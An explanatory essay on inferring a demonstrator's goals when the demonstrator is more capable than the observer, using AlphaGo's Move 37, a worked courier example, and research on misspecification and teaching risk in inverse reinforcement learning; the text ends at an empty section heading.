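# Learning from demonstrators more capable than the learner, whose moves look unfamiliar

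## Move 37, and how goals are inferred from behaviour

Learning from demonstration means learning a skill, or working out a goal, by watching another agent act. The agent acting is the demonstrator, and the person or program watching is the observer. An observer who also tries to act as well as the demonstrator is a learner. One branch of the field, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), studies how to infer a demonstrator's goal from its actions. Most IRL methods make the common-sense assumption that the goal is probably whatever would make those actions sensible. This assumption can mislead the observer when the demonstrator is much better at the task, because some of the demonstrator's best actions will then look like bad ones.

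The best-known case comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles. AlphaGo played Move 37, which people still discuss, in the second game, on 10 March.

### Game 2

Go players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19 by 19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. AlphaGo played Black, and its 19th stone, which was move 37 counting both players' moves, was a shoulder hit. ITPro's *‘A definitive preview of the AI era’* describes a shoulder hit as a stone placed diagonally against an opponent's stone to reduce the opponent's territory. Lee's stone was on the fourth line from the right-hand edge, and AlphaGo placed its stone on the fifth. Shoulder hits against third-line stones are routine, but a shoulder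 hit against a fourth-line stone lets the opponent take territory along the fourth line, which Go players in 2016 conventionally considered too much to give away.

Michael Redmond, a professional of the top rank who was commentating in English, called the move creative and said he didn't think he had seen it in a top player's game. In *From games to biology and beyond*, his tenth-anniversary essay, DeepMind co-founder Hassabis (2026) recalls that professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost 5–0 to an earlier version of the program and then played hundreds of test games against it for DeepMind. According to Neuron Makers, he said afterwards that the move was not a human move, and that it was beautiful. Lee took nearly fifteen minutes to play his next move.

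The game lasted 211 moves. By then both players had used their two hours and were in overtime, which in this match was three 60-second countdown periods. According to the British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016), Lee was in his last period and a few points behind when he resigned. He told the press conference that he was "quite speechless" and had never felt he was leading.

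Move 37 was very probably a good move, but the claim that it decided the game relies a good deal on hindsight. Hassabis writes that it "proved to be decisive", because a hundred or so moves later the stone was in exactly the right place. People who went through the game move by move were more reserved. An Younggil, a professional player, called Lee's answer "exquisite" and thought the lead changed hands several times before the endgame. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a University at Buffalo page, cites an expert commentary that puts Lee ahead for several stretches after the move. In Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), the Korean commentator Yoo Changhyuk blames the defeat on mistakes that Lee made in overtime. The move itself has held up well. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo, a later Go engine, would make one other exchange first and then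 play it too.

### How AlphaGo chose its moves

AlphaGo combined two neural networks with a search. The policy network assigns a probability to every legal move. DeepMind first trained it to imitate people using 30 million moves from human games, until it predicted the human's move 57 percent of the time. The previous record, according to Google's *AlphaGo*, was 44 percent. DeepMind then had the program play against itself and made the moves that led to wins more likely, a trial-and-error method called reinforcement learning. The value network, trained on those self-play games, predicts the winner from a given position.

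The search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), uses both networks to look ahead. It runs through a great many imagined continuations from the current position. At each step of a continuation it follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + u(s,a), \qquad u(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the average result so far of trying move $a$ in position $s$, $P(s,a)$ is the policy network's probability for the move, and $N(s,a)$ counts how often the search has already tried it. Moves that a strong human would consider therefore get attention early, and the bonus $u$ fades as the results come in. When a continuation reaches a new position, the value network scores it, a fast simulated game played out to the end supplies a second score, and the blend of the two updates the averages along the line that led there. At the end AlphaGo plays the move that the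 search tried most often.

AlphaGo's successors learned without human games. AlphaGo Zero learned Go starting from completely random play, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess), given only the rules. Playing strength is usually measured by Elo rating, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts their expected scores. A player 200 points ahead is expected to score about 76 percent, and a player 400 points ahead about 91 percent. Because only the differences are meaningful, a rating is informative only relative to the pool of players who produced it.

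### What "1 in 10,000" measures

After the match, Google wrote that, "based on our data", move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. Google did not say which network produced the figure. Envisioning's *Move 37*, a glossary entry and not a strong source, attributes it to the policy network. This is very probably right, since that network was first trained to imitate human players. The simpler policy that AlphaGo used for fast simulated games had also learned from human moves, but it predicted them far less accurately. The human games in DeepMind's original training set came from strong amateurs on an internet server, so the "human" in the figure is closer to a very good club player than to Lee Sedol.

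The number estimates how likely a human is to play the move, not how good the move is. There were 325 empty points on the board when AlphaGo played, and a network that imitates strong players will give most of them a tiny probability, usually because they are terrible moves. AlphaGo chose this one because of the other term in the formula, the action value $Q$. Bailey concludes in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that $Q$ must have been very high to overcome the very low probability of human play.

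Google gave the same 1 in 10,000 probability for one of Lee's moves, move 78 of game 4, which led to his only win. A low probability therefore doesn't show that a move is a machine insight or a blunder, since Lee's move was neither.

### From actions to goals

A reinforcement learning program normally starts with a reward function, a rule that scores each situation and so defines what the program should achieve. It then looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with the behaviour and infers the reward function. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes this as finding out why an expert acts in a certain way, whereas plain imitation means learning how. A learner that knows the expert's goal can work out what to do when the situation changes, while a copied action helps only in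 situations like the one the expert faced.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who gave the first general algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in 2000, found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes all actions equally good, so it fits anything a demonstrator might do. In 2007, Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir recast the problem in terms of probability. Their method considers how likely the observed actions would be under each candidate goal, which is a much more demanding test than whether the goal is consistent with them.

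For each candidate goal $g$, let $Q_g(s,a)$ be the total reward that the demonstrator can expect, if $g$ is its goal, from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting well from then on. The standard assumption is that better actions are more likely, in this exact sense:

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_g(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_g(s,a')}}$$

Researchers call an agent that behaves like this Boltzmann-rational. The number $\beta$ says how reliable it is. At $\beta = 0$ it picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows it settles on the best action every time. Bayes' rule then turns the prediction into an inference. The observer starts with a prior probability $P(g)$ for each goal and multiplies in the likelihood of every action seen:

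$$P(g \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(g) \prod_t P(a_t \mid s_t, g)$$

The all-zero reward now fits the demonstrations poorly, because it makes all actions equally likely, while any goal that favours the demonstrator's actions gives them a higher probability.

In an example with invented numbers, a walker at a junction is heading for either a café or a library, and you think the two equally likely. The value of each action is minus the number of minutes the walk will then take, and $\beta = 1$. If she wants the café, going east takes 5 minutes and going north takes 7, so the formula puts the chance that she goes east at 88 percent. If she wants the library, east takes 6 minutes and north takes 5, and the chance that she goes east falls to 27 percent. When she goes east, the probability that she wants the café rises from 50 to 77 percent. If she made the same choice at a second junction with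 the same numbers, it would rise to 91 percent.

People seem to reason in roughly this way. In 2009, Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum showed volunteers simple animations of a figure moving around obstacles towards one of several possible targets, and asked which target it was after. A model built on the same inversion of planning closely matched the volunteers' judgments.

### What the observer must already know

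Everything in these formulas depends on $Q_g$, which the observer has to compute because the demonstrator does not provide it. A short program can do this exactly for a small maze, but nobody can for Go, where the strongest player has the best approximation. The method therefore assumes, usually implicitly, that the observer can work out the value of each action under each candidate goal at least as well as the demonstrator can.

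Suppose the walker knows of a gate to the east that cuts the library trip to 3 minutes, and you don't. She is now just as likely to go east if she wants the library as if she wants the café, so an observer who knows about the gate learns nothing about her goal from her choice and should stay at 50 percent. You still put the café at 77 percent after the first junction and 91 percent after the second, and the calculation contains no sign of the error.

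Researchers who relax the assumption of a competent match between the two sides have mostly done so in the other direction, for demonstrators who make errors. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, object that IRL typically looks for a reward function under which the demonstrator appears near-optimal, so that a clumsy demonstrator produces a clumsy learner. Their method, T-REX, starts from poor demonstrations that someone has ranked from worst to best. It trains a neural network to assign rewards to situations in such a way that the better demonstration of any pair gets the higher total. If $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the totals for two demonstrations, the network's probability that $j$ is the better one is

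$$\frac{e^{R_j}}{e^{R_i} + e^{R_j}}$$

which is the same S-shaped curve that converts an Elo difference into an expected score. A second program then learns to maximise the inferred reward.

In one set of experiments, the demonstrations came from simulated robots early in learning to move forward, and the network trained on 5,000 random pairs of 50-step snippets. Across these robot tasks and a set of Atari video games, the resulting programs often did more than twice as well as the best demonstration. The network had evidently inferred what the demonstrators were attempting and could recognise a better attempt.

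T-REX needs the demonstrations to be ranked, though, and in the robot experiments they were ranked by their true score. A weak observer of a strong demonstrator may have no way to rank them. The problem is also different. The assumption that Brown and colleagues criticise, that the demonstrator is near-optimal, is roughly true of AlphaGo, and the error lies in the observer's values. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe methods that reduce an expert's influence on the learner where the expert's data seem unreliable. If a 2016 professional had decided what seemed unreliable, such a method might well have discarded move 37.

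### Why Go is the easy case

If we use the values that a professional would have assigned in 2016, the formula gives move 37 a low probability for a strong player who wants to win. The observer then has to revise an assumption, and can conclude that AlphaGo had a different goal, lower $\beta$ and treat the move as a mistake, or suspect that the values are wrong.

The commentators in Seoul never had to consider the first of these. Everybody knew DeepMind had built AlphaGo to win, so the prior on that goal was close to 1 and one odd move could not shift it much. They only had to decide whether AlphaGo had made a mistake or they had misjudged the move, and within hours they had the game's result to help them decide.

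Even so, AlphaGo's goal was a little less obvious than it looked. AlphaGo maximised its probability of winning, whatever the margin. It would choose a 99 percent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 percent chance of winning by 20 points. Human players tend to judge how safe their lead is by its size, and when AlphaGo gave up points late in game 2, at move 167, commentators took it for a plain blunder. An Younggil suggested that such slack-looking moves might be better read as "a declaration of victory". So observers who knew the rules, the opponent and the program's general purpose could still misread a move because they were slightly wrong about its exact goal.

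Outside games, the observer is usually trying to find out what the goal is, and the prior on any one goal is far below 1. For example, a doctor might prescribe a drug that makes the patient feel worse for a month before it helps. To a relative who doesn't know that it helps later, the prescription fits a wish to run up the bill better than a wish to cure the patient. If the treatment is good but has several more steps like this, each one will make the relative more certain of the wrong goal.

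## Inferring a goal when the observer plans less well or has a worse model of the world

### The shortcut example

A courier has a parcel for one of two addresses, A or B, and you are trying to work out which. You think the two equally likely. She comes to a fork and goes right. On your map the trip to A takes 6 minutes by the left-hand road and 8 by the right, and the trip to B takes 8 by the left and 6 by the right. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The value of each action is minus the number of minutes, as it was for the walker, but the courier chooses more reliably, with $\beta = 2$. The Boltzmann formula gives

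$$P(\text{right} \mid A) = \frac{e^{-16}}{e^{-12} + e^{-16}} \approx 0.018, \qquad P(\text{right} \mid B) = \frac{e^{-12}}{e^{-12} + e^{-16}} \approx 0.982$$

and Bayes' rule makes you 98 percent sure that she is going to B.

But the courier knows a shortcut off the right-hand road that cuts the trip to A to 3 minutes and doesn't change the trip to B. If she wants A, she goes right with probability 0.998. As with the walker's gate, an observer who knew about the shortcut would stay at 50 percent. The courier's reliability makes an observer who doesn't know about it more overconfident. With $\beta = 4$, that observer would be 99.97 percent sure of B.

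### Treating the surprise as noise

The easiest fix is to assume that the courier chooses less carefully. With $\beta = 0.5$, the probability of B drops to 73 percent. That is a better answer, but it comes from mistaking her superior knowledge for carelessness. The improvement is also temporary, because the probability returns to 98 percent if she makes the same choice at four such forks.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a formal reason to think that $\beta$ is the wrong thing to adjust. They consider an observer with unlimited data on the demonstrator's behaviour, and ask which false assumptions still let it recover a reward function that ranks all policies correctly. An observer who assumes Boltzmann-rationality can be wrong about $\beta$ by any amount, because a wrong $\beta$ in effect only multiplies the inferred rewards by a constant.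 If the observer only needs to know which behaviour is optimal, the demonstrator needn't be Boltzmann-rational at all, as long as the best actions are always the most likely. An observer who assumes perfect optimality doesn't have this tolerance for error. So a wrong $\beta$ does little lasting harm, and a better one can't make up for a bad map. In the shortcut example, B comes out ahead at every $\beta$ above zero.

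*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) uses a more elaborate version of the same repair, with the same limit. For each of several demonstrators, it estimates a precision, $\beta$, and a bias in the reward that the demonstrator perceives. Imprecise demonstrators then count for less in the estimate of the true reward. This makes sense for a group of people with uneven skill. But if one courier in a fleet knew the shortcut, the method would have to attribute her odd turns to imprecision or bias, because it has no other way to represent them.

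### Leaving room for something unknown

You could instead allow that the courier may know something you don't. If she does, you can't predict her turns, so you assume she goes right with probability 0.5 whatever her goal. If you give this a 10 percent chance of being the case, the probability of B is 93 percent. If you give it a 50 percent chance, the probability of B falls to 74 percent.

I think of this as the more honest repair, because it puts the doubt on the map and not on the courier.

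That still doesn't get you to the correct 50 percent. You would have to be certain that she knows something you don't, and then you could learn nothing from her moves. Your doubt also fades when it shouldn't. A courier who knows five shortcuts would go right at five similar forks, but an initial 10 percent allowance would then leave you 99.6 percent sure of B, because someone truly unpredictable would have gone left about half the time.

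### Inferring the map along with the goal

A more specific repair treats the map as a second unknown. For every pair of a goal $g$ and a map $m$, the observer computes

$$P(g, m \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(g)\,P(m) \prod_t P(a_t \mid s_t, g, m)$$

and then adds up the probabilities of all the pairs that share a goal. If you give the shortcut a 10 percent chance of existing, the courier's turn leaves B at 89 percent and raises the shortcut to 18 percent.

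| What the observer assumes | P(right, if A) | P(right, if B) | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own map, β = 2 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 98% |
| Own map, β = 0.5 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 73% |
| 10% chance of something unknown | 0.066 | 0.934 | 93% |
| 50% chance of something unknown | 0.259 | 0.741 | 74% |
| 10% chance of this shortcut | 0.116 | 0.982 | 89% |
| 50% chance of this shortcut | 0.508 | 0.982 | 66% |
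| True map | 0.998 | 0.982 | 50% |

Allowing for the shortcut helps only a little after one turn, but it helps more when you see choices that seem to conflict. Suppose the courier comes to a second fork, in a neighbourhood you know well, where left is 2 minutes quicker for A and right is 2 minutes quicker for B. She goes left. On your original map, the evidence from the two turns cancels out and you are back at 50 percent for A. If you had allowed a 10 percent chance of the shortcut, you would now put A at 87 percent and the shortcut at 76 percent, because only a courier who wants A and knows the shortcut would have good reason to make both turns.

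Cognitive scientists use this kind of joint inference to model how people work out what others think and want. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) describes a version close to the courier's case, in which the agent has complete knowledge of her surroundings and the observer doesn't. The model lists every combination of a goal and a starting state of the world, weights each by its prior probability, and multiplies that weight by the likelihood of each action the agent takes. The observer can therefore use the agent's actions to learn about the world as well as her goal.

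Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Getting to Know One Another*, did something similar for abilities. Their robot helped a person collect the items on a shopping list that it couldn't see, and the robot and the person were each unable to pick up certain items. The robot estimated what the person wanted and what she could do at the same time. It did better than a planner without a model of abilities in simulations, and also earned higher rewards in experiments with 28 people. The robot had the advantage, though, of seeing whether each attempt succeeded.

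A weaker observer can use joint inference only over the maps it has thought of. For example, it can't give a shortcut a 10 percent chance of existing if it has never considered that shortcut.

### Learning the map on tasks with a known goal

Knowledge and goals are easier to tell apart if the observer sometimes knows the goal. Suppose you follow the courier on a delivery that you know is for A, and she goes right. The probability of the shortcut rises from 10 percent to 86 percent. On her next delivery, to an address you don't know, she goes right again, and you now give B a probability of only 53 percent.

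Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, built a method on this idea, for people whose beliefs about the world are wrong. Ordinary IRL assumes that the demonstrator knows what each action leads to, and solves for the reward. Their method starts with tasks whose reward $R$ is known and solves for $T$, the demonstrator's own beliefs about what each action leads to. The two are linked by

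$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)}$$

where $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number below 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. The method looks for the $T$ whose values make the observed actions most likely.

A single task isn't enough, because a person who believed that every action leads straight to the target might take any of them. The researchers therefore used several tasks, and in some experiments they also restricted $T$ to outcomes that are possible in the real world.

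They first tested the method on simulated users in a grid of 49 squares whose controls didn't do what the users believed, so that pressing left might move them down. Standard IRL failed to learn these users' rewards, but it succeeded when given the beliefs that their method had recovered from other tasks. A method that learned rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than IRL with the recovered beliefs.

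Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The physics of a slower version of the game best explained their play. Reddy and colleagues used those physics to infer where each player was trying to go, then had the program take the action that would actually lead there. With this help, the players landed significantly more often and crashed less. When asked whether the game had carried out their intended actions, they gave an average rating of 5.25 on a seven-point scale with help and 2.75 without it.

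In all these experiments the observer knew the true physics and the demonstrator was mistaken. Starting with known goals and moving to unknown ones applies just as well when the observer is the one who is mistaken. Restricting outcomes to those possible in the real world does not, because a weaker observer would have to rely on its own idea of what is possible, which would exclude the shortcut. The method has also recovered only simple beliefs, with at most seven adjustable parameters in the tasks with continuous movement.

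### Why behaviour can't separate knowledge from desire

A deeper reason for the rival method's poor results is that behaviour alone does not determine an agent's reward function. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides an agent into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns rewards into behaviour and so includes the agent's skill, biases and false beliefs. A pair fits the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. Even if the observer knows the environment fully and predicts the agent's behaviour perfectly, every reward function fits, because for any $R$ there is a planner that produces $\pi$ regardless of the reward.

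Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and find that some absurd pairs have programs about as short as any pair that fits $\pi$ can have. In one, the agent wants nothing and simply follows $\pi$. In another, the agent gets a reward of 1 for doing what $\pi$ prescribes and greedily maximizes its reward. In a third, the agent gets a reward of −1 for the same actions and always picks the action with the lowest reward. Any pair that fits has to contain the information in $\pi$, and these pairs add only a line or two of code.

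An explanation that people would accept is more complex, because it has to specify which of the agent's choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. For instance, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for a product, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, so a realistic model of the planner has to include that difference. Simplicity can't even distinguish a goal from its opposite, because reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour the same and makes the description hardly any longer.

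Armstrong and Mindermann prove the claim about the absurd pairs, given a reasonable programming language. They conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex, and support this with informal arguments. An obvious objection is that people routinely infer each other's goals and often agree. They reply that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions can't have come from observation alone.

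With a stronger demonstrator, a readily available assumption of this kind is that she is good at what she does. This rules out the agent who always picks the worst action, but not the agent who wants nothing or the one who is rewarded for following $\pi$, since both are perfectly rational by their own standards. It also doesn't establish which map she is using. If a fully competent courier turns right, she is going to B according to your map, but may be going to A according to hers.

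More varied evidence helps if the observer understands the variation. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) considers two experts who want the same thing but act in different environments or discount the future differently. It derives an exact condition under which the two policies together determine the reward, up to an added constant. The condition fails for any number of experts if some part of the world changes independently of everything else, as the weather might. The paper's main results also assume that the observer knows how each environment works. A weaker observer would therefore do best to watch the demonstrator in places the observer understands, like the courier's second fork.

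### What a small error in the map can do

The shortcut is a large error, but small errors can matter too. Skalse and Abate showed in 2022 that none of the standard models of behaviour tolerates any error about what actions lead to if the inferred reward must have exactly the same optimal policies as the true one. They presumed that a small error would still leave the inferred reward similar to the true one.

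Their next paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), showed that this isn't guaranteed. It measures the distance between two reward functions, which is 0 when they rank all policies the same way and 1 when they are exact opposites. If the observer's model of the world contains any error, however slight, the observer can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the reward function it infers and the true one. Skalse and Abate regard 0.5 as very large.

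For example, suppose (again with invented numbers) you think a gate on the right-hand road is open half the time. Take any reward function, add 1,000 points for going right and finding the gate open, and subtract 1,000 for going right and finding it closed. By your estimate, these changes cancel out on average, so the courier would behave the same with or without them, and you can't tell from her behaviour which reward she has. But if the gate is actually open 51 percent of the time, the changes add an average of 20 points each time she goes right. And if you think an outcome is impossible, her behaviour doesn't limit the reward you might assign to it.

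These results apply fully to a weaker observer, because the proofs only compare the observer's assumptions with the truth, regardless of who is more capable. However, they describe the worst case, and Skalse and Abate suggest that the observer may escape some of them by considering a narrower set of rewards that includes the true one. Narrowing the set isn't always enough. In the shortcut example, you considered only two goals, one of which was correct, and still ended up almost sure of the wrong one when she was heading for A.

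A learner that only needs to perform well, without identifying the demonstrator's goal, is in a somewhat better position. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) derives an upper limit on how much performance such a learner loses to this kind of mismatch, and proposes a more robust version of a standard IRL method to reduce the loss. This limit doesn't show that the learner has found the right goal, which it will need when circumstances change.

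### Looking less far ahead

An observer can have a perfect map and still plan badly. Suppose the shortcut is on your map but has more turns than you can follow in your head. You still estimate 8 minutes to A by the right-hand road, and you are still 98 percent sure that the goal is B. Joint inference helps much less here, because no road is missing from your map, and if you could trace the route you would already have counted it. You can only allow for the general chance that you have overlooked something. The commentators at move 37 were in this position, since they knew the rules of Go as well as AlphaGo did.

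IRL researchers often represent limited foresight with the discount factor $\gamma$. Suppose a demonstrator gives up 3 points now for 10 points in ten steps' time. If her $\gamma$ is 0.9, the later reward is worth about 3.5 points today, so she is right to wait. An observer who assumes $\gamma = 0.8$ thinks that ten steps shrink a reward to about a tenth of its size, and concludes that she must be expecting at least 28 points. The observer overestimates how much she values the later reward because he underestimates her patience.

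Skalse and Abate prove the same worst-case result for the discount factor as for the map, and the reason is easy to see in the algebra. Give every situation $s$ an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, and change the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The demonstrator now gains a bonus on arriving in each situation and loses it on leaving. Over a whole journey these additions sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting point $s_0$, so they don't change what she should do. For someone who discounts by $\gamma'$ instead, the gains and losses don't quite cancel, and an extra reward of $(\gamma - \gamma')\,\Phi(s')$ remains at every step. Since $\Phi$ can be as large as you like, even a tiny difference between $\gamma$ and $\gamma'$ can leave an extra reward that outweighs the original. Nobody knows a person's discount factor exactly, and published estimates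 vary widely.

Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023) nevertheless report, in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that a horizon shorter than the true one often gives better results faster. They argue that the horizon controls how many different policies the observer can consider. With a long horizon and few demonstrations, the observer can easily find a reward that fits the data by accident, and a shorter horizon rules out many of these accidental fits. The two findings are compatible because Skalse and Abate consider the worst case with unlimited data, while Xu and colleagues consider what tends to work when data are scarce.

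A weaker observer gets only part of this advantage. Xu and colleagues consider an observer who can choose the horizon and use a longer one when there is enough data to support it. They propose learning the horizon together with the reward. An observer who can't plan far ahead can search only the horizons it can plan over. If the demonstrator's goal becomes apparent only over a longer horizon, more demonstrations may just make the observer surer of the wrong goal, as seeing the doctor's next few prescriptions would for the patient's relative.

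## When the observer lacks the concepts the goal depends on

The courier's observer considered the right two goals and was wrong only about the roads. An observer can also lack the concept that a goal depends on. Suppose a driver keeps to smooth roads because her passenger gets carsick, and a self-driving car learns from records of her speed, distance and fuel use. The car can consider many goals, but none that involves carsickness, so watching her drive for another year won't lead it to the right one.

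Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) quantify this problem in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*. They call the demonstrator a teacher because, in their model, she wants the learner to succeed. The learner's worldview is what it can perceive, and a worldview mismatch is a difference between what the teacher and the learner perceive.

### Teaching risk

Let $\phi(s)$ be a list of $k$ numbers, or features, that describes situation $s$. The true reward is a weighted sum of the features,

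$$R(s) = w^* \cdot \phi(s)$$

where $w^*$ is a vector of weights with length 1. The teacher sees all of $\phi(s)$. The learner sees only $A\phi(s)$, where $A$ is a matrix with one row for each quantity that the learner can measure. In the simplest case, $A$ keeps some of the features and drops the others.

Let $\mu(\pi)$ be the expected total of each feature under policy $\pi$, with later steps discounted. The policy's expected reward is $w^* \cdot \mu(\pi)$, so a learner that matches the teacher's feature totals earns the same expected reward. Several standard IRL methods therefore look for a policy with matching totals. But a learner with worldview $A$ can match only the totals it sees. Its actual totals may differ from the teacher's by any vector in the kernel of $A$, the set of vectors that $A$ maps to zero.

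The teaching risk is the length of the projection of $w^*$ onto that kernel:

$$\rho(A; w^*) = \left\| \mathrm{pr}_{\ker A}(w^*) \right\| = \max_{v \in \ker A,\ \|v\| \le 1} w^* \cdot v$$

It is 0 if the learner sees everything that the reward depends on, and 1 if it sees nothing that the reward depends on.

Theorem 1 explains why this is worth measuring. Suppose the learner matches everything it can see, and let $d = \mu(\pi_T) - \mu(\pi_L)$ be the remaining difference between the teacher's totals and its own. Since $d$ lies in the kernel, the visible part of $w^*$ is at right angles to it and contributes nothing to the difference in reward. The invisible part has length $\rho$, so

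$$\left| w^* \cdot d \right| \le \rho \, \|d\|$$

If the learner matches the visible totals only to within $\varepsilon$, the limit becomes

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma(A)} + \rho \cdot \mathrm{diam}\,\mu(\Pi)$$

Here $\sigma(A)$ measures the weakest response of $A$ to a visible difference, and $\mathrm{diam}\,\mu(\Pi)$ is the largest distance between the feature totals of any two policies. A good match and a low risk therefore guarantee that the learner does nearly as well as the teacher. A high risk removes the guarantee, although the learner may still do well by luck.

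### Five cells in a row

Haug and colleagues illustrate the problem with five cells in a row. The agent starts in a random cell and must move one cell left or right at every step. From left to right, the cells are worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 before normalising. The best policy moves right until it reaches cell 5 and then alternates between cells 4 and 5.

If the learner sees only whether it is in the middle cell, the teaching risk is 1, because the weight on that cell is zero. The learner can count how often the best policy passes through the middle, but going left and alternating between cells 1 and 2 gives exactly the same count. The example doesn't specify a discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the listed weights, the best policy earns about 6.2 and its mirror image about −6.2. After normalising, the gap is 7.85 and the limit from Theorem 1 is 8.30, so the worst case the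 theorem allows can nearly happen.

The teacher can lower the risk by teaching the learner to recognise more cells. The risk is the square root of the share of the squared weights that the learner still misses:

| Cells the learner sees | Squared weights it misses, out of 2.5 | Teaching risk |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 3 and 5 | 1.5 | 0.77 |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 5 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
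| All five | 0 | 0 |

The risk falls slowly because of the square root. A learner that sees four of the five cells, including the two most important, still has a risk of about a third.

### Why a weaker demonstration can be safer

A teacher who can't change what the learner sees can still choose a different demonstration. Suppose she goes to the middle and then alternates between cells 3 and 4, which earns only about 2.1. The learner might copy this correctly or alternate between cells 2 and 3 instead, which earns about −2.1. This comparison leaves out policies that choose at random. The demonstration is worse than the teacher's best, but it improves the worst outcome from −6.2 to −2.1.

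In this example, the only way to reduce the possible loss is to reduce the possible gain, because every policy has a mirror image that looks the same to this learner. A demonstration worth 2.1 therefore always carries the risk of −2.1. If the learner is equally likely to pick either version, it earns zero on average whichever demonstration it sees. The weaker demonstration also teaches the wrong goal. It visits the middle cell as often as possible, so the learner will probably conclude that this cell is valuable, when it is worth nothing.

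Experiments with people point to a similar trade-off between a teacher's skill and how well the learner can follow. In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2024), a computer teacher revealed one labelled example from each category to a student, who then labelled the remaining items on a grid. The researchers varied how closely the student's arrangement of the items matched the teacher's, which they called alignment. Across 480 participants, a teacher who made no errors but had an alignment score of 0.3 did about as well as one with an error rate of 40 percent and an alignment score of 0.8. The researchers introduced the teacher's errors into the data afterwards, and the benefit of high alignment was less clear when the categories ran in columns, which people seemed not to expect. Students labelled items rather than acting, so the study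 supports the general idea more than it supports the five-cell result.

### When the best behaviour looks wrong

Apart from the all-zero reward, a learner that sees only the middle cell can consider only goals that reward being there and goals that penalize it. The best policies average about 4.65 visits to the middle if it is rewarded and about 0.2 if it is penalized, with later visits counted for less. The teacher's best policy averages 0.54 visits, so it looks like a mistake under either kind of goal.

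Proposition 1 generalises this. If the teaching risk is above zero, a truly optimal policy is suboptimal under every reward the learner can express, again except the all-zero reward. This is a formal version of an expert move that looks wrong. The courier's observer found a goal that fitted her behaviour and became surer of it, whereas here no choice of weights gives the learner a goal that fits.

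Move 37 fits this case less closely, because the commentators knew that AlphaGo's goal was to win. But people can't work out how a Go position will play to the end of the game, so they judge it by features such as how much territory each side has along the fourth line. If the move was good for a reason that none of those features captured, no reweighting of them would have made it look best.

A solid ball illustrates why the proposition holds. Its points are the feature totals of all possible policies, and its shadow on the ground is the learner's view. A policy looks optimal to the learner, under some reward, only if its shadow falls on the rim, which means the policy lies on the ball's equator. The truly best policy is the point of the ball furthest in the direction of $w^*$. If $w^*$ tilts even slightly upwards, that point lies above the equator and its shadow falls inside the rim. When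 the tilt is small, the shadow is still close to the rim. At a risk of 0.1, it is 99.5 percent of the way from the centre to the rim. Theorem 2 shows more generally that when the risk is small, the optimal policy is nearly optimal under some reward the learner can express.

The proof of Proposition 1 assumes that the set of feature totals is solid with a smooth surface, like the ball. Haug and colleagues call this a technical assumption, but it matters more than that suggests. Their model has finitely many situations and actions, which gives the set flat faces and corners. A corner can be the best point for many different rewards, so a learner may be able to make sense of the best policy even when the risk is well above zero.

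This happens in the five-cell example as soon as the learner can recognise cell 5. With a reward of 1 for cell 5 and 0 elsewhere, the teacher's best policy is optimal, and no other policy visits cell 5 as often. A learner that matches the visible totals therefore has to copy the teacher exactly, even though the teaching risk is still 0.77. So Proposition 1 is best read as a warning about what can happen when concepts are missing. Theorems 1 and 2 don't require the smooth surface.

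### Noticing that a concept is missing

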